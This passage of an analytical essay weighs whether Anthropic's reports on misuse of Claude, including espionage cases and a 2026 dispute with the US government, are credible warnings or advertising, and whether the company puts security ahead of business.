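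Anthropic objected that the government had described only a narrow weakness and that other companies' models had the same ability. Dozens of security leaders warned that the ban could weaken American defences (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). A bipartisan group of House members demanded an explanation (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, 2026). The government had lifted the restrictions by early July.

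Uren blamed both sides and advised Anthropic to stop talking about how dangerous its models were, because governments do not like hearing it. Following that advice may be good for business, but it would leave the public less informed. The misuse reports did not directly cause the ban, so the ban is only weak evidence of how much publishing them harms Anthropic.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

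Anthropic's motives are a reason to check its reports, but not to reject them. A lock company's report of a burglary can be true even if it helps the company sell locks.

Four features help separate a useful warning from an advertisement. Usable detail lets readers protect themselves and test the report's claims. Admissions that embarrass the company, such as a description of failed safeguards, make a report more believable because an advertiser would usually leave them out. Corrections show that a company will fix a mistake even when this makes its story less impressive. Outside checks matter most, because without them a company can choose which weaknesses to admit.

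Anthropic's account of the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, from September 2026, does well on most of these. Anthropic included indicators and admitted that the group had used Claude throughout, which reflects poorly on Claude's safeguards. Microsoft's report supports part of the account, though not the theft of drone technology. Anthropic does not appear to have corrected the account, though it may not have needed correction.

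The November 2025 espionage report is the weaker example. Anthropic admitted Claude's mistakes and quickly corrected the attack speed it had reported, which are good signs of honesty. But the report lacks usable detail and outside checks, so readers can't verify how much of the work Claude did. Security teams needed evidence, so the report was much less useful to them than to members of Congress, who wanted an example.

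### When security and business conflict

Herb Lin's test is whether Anthropic will put its business second when its own policy staff raise a legitimate national security concern. Publishing a report about someone else's misuse of Claude rarely forces the company to choose between security and profit, so it rarely puts Anthropic to that test.

The record so far is mixed. Anthropic briefly delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a later model over safety concerns. It also kept Mythos Preview from the general public, which probably cost it sales. But it released the more usable version of Mythos 5 without training that it now thinks it should have included.

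The June 2026 dispute shows how hard the test is to apply. Uren reported that, according to an official, the administration had asked Anthropic to delay Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and the company had declined. That looks like Anthropic putting business ahead of security, but the concern came from the government, not from Anthropic's own staff, and many security experts thought it was exaggerated. Lin's test covers only "legitimate" concerns, and before a release Anthropic often decides which ones are legitimate.

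None of the known delays required Anthropic to give up a major product for long. A harder case would be a finding that called for keeping a profitable model off the market for a year while a competitor sold something similar. If Anthropic released the model anyway, outsiders might never hear of the finding.

Lin said in September 2025 that nobody could know how the company would choose, and wondered whether its leaders would still be there in two years. In late 2026 Amodei and Clark were still there, but they were preparing to answer to public shareholders as well.
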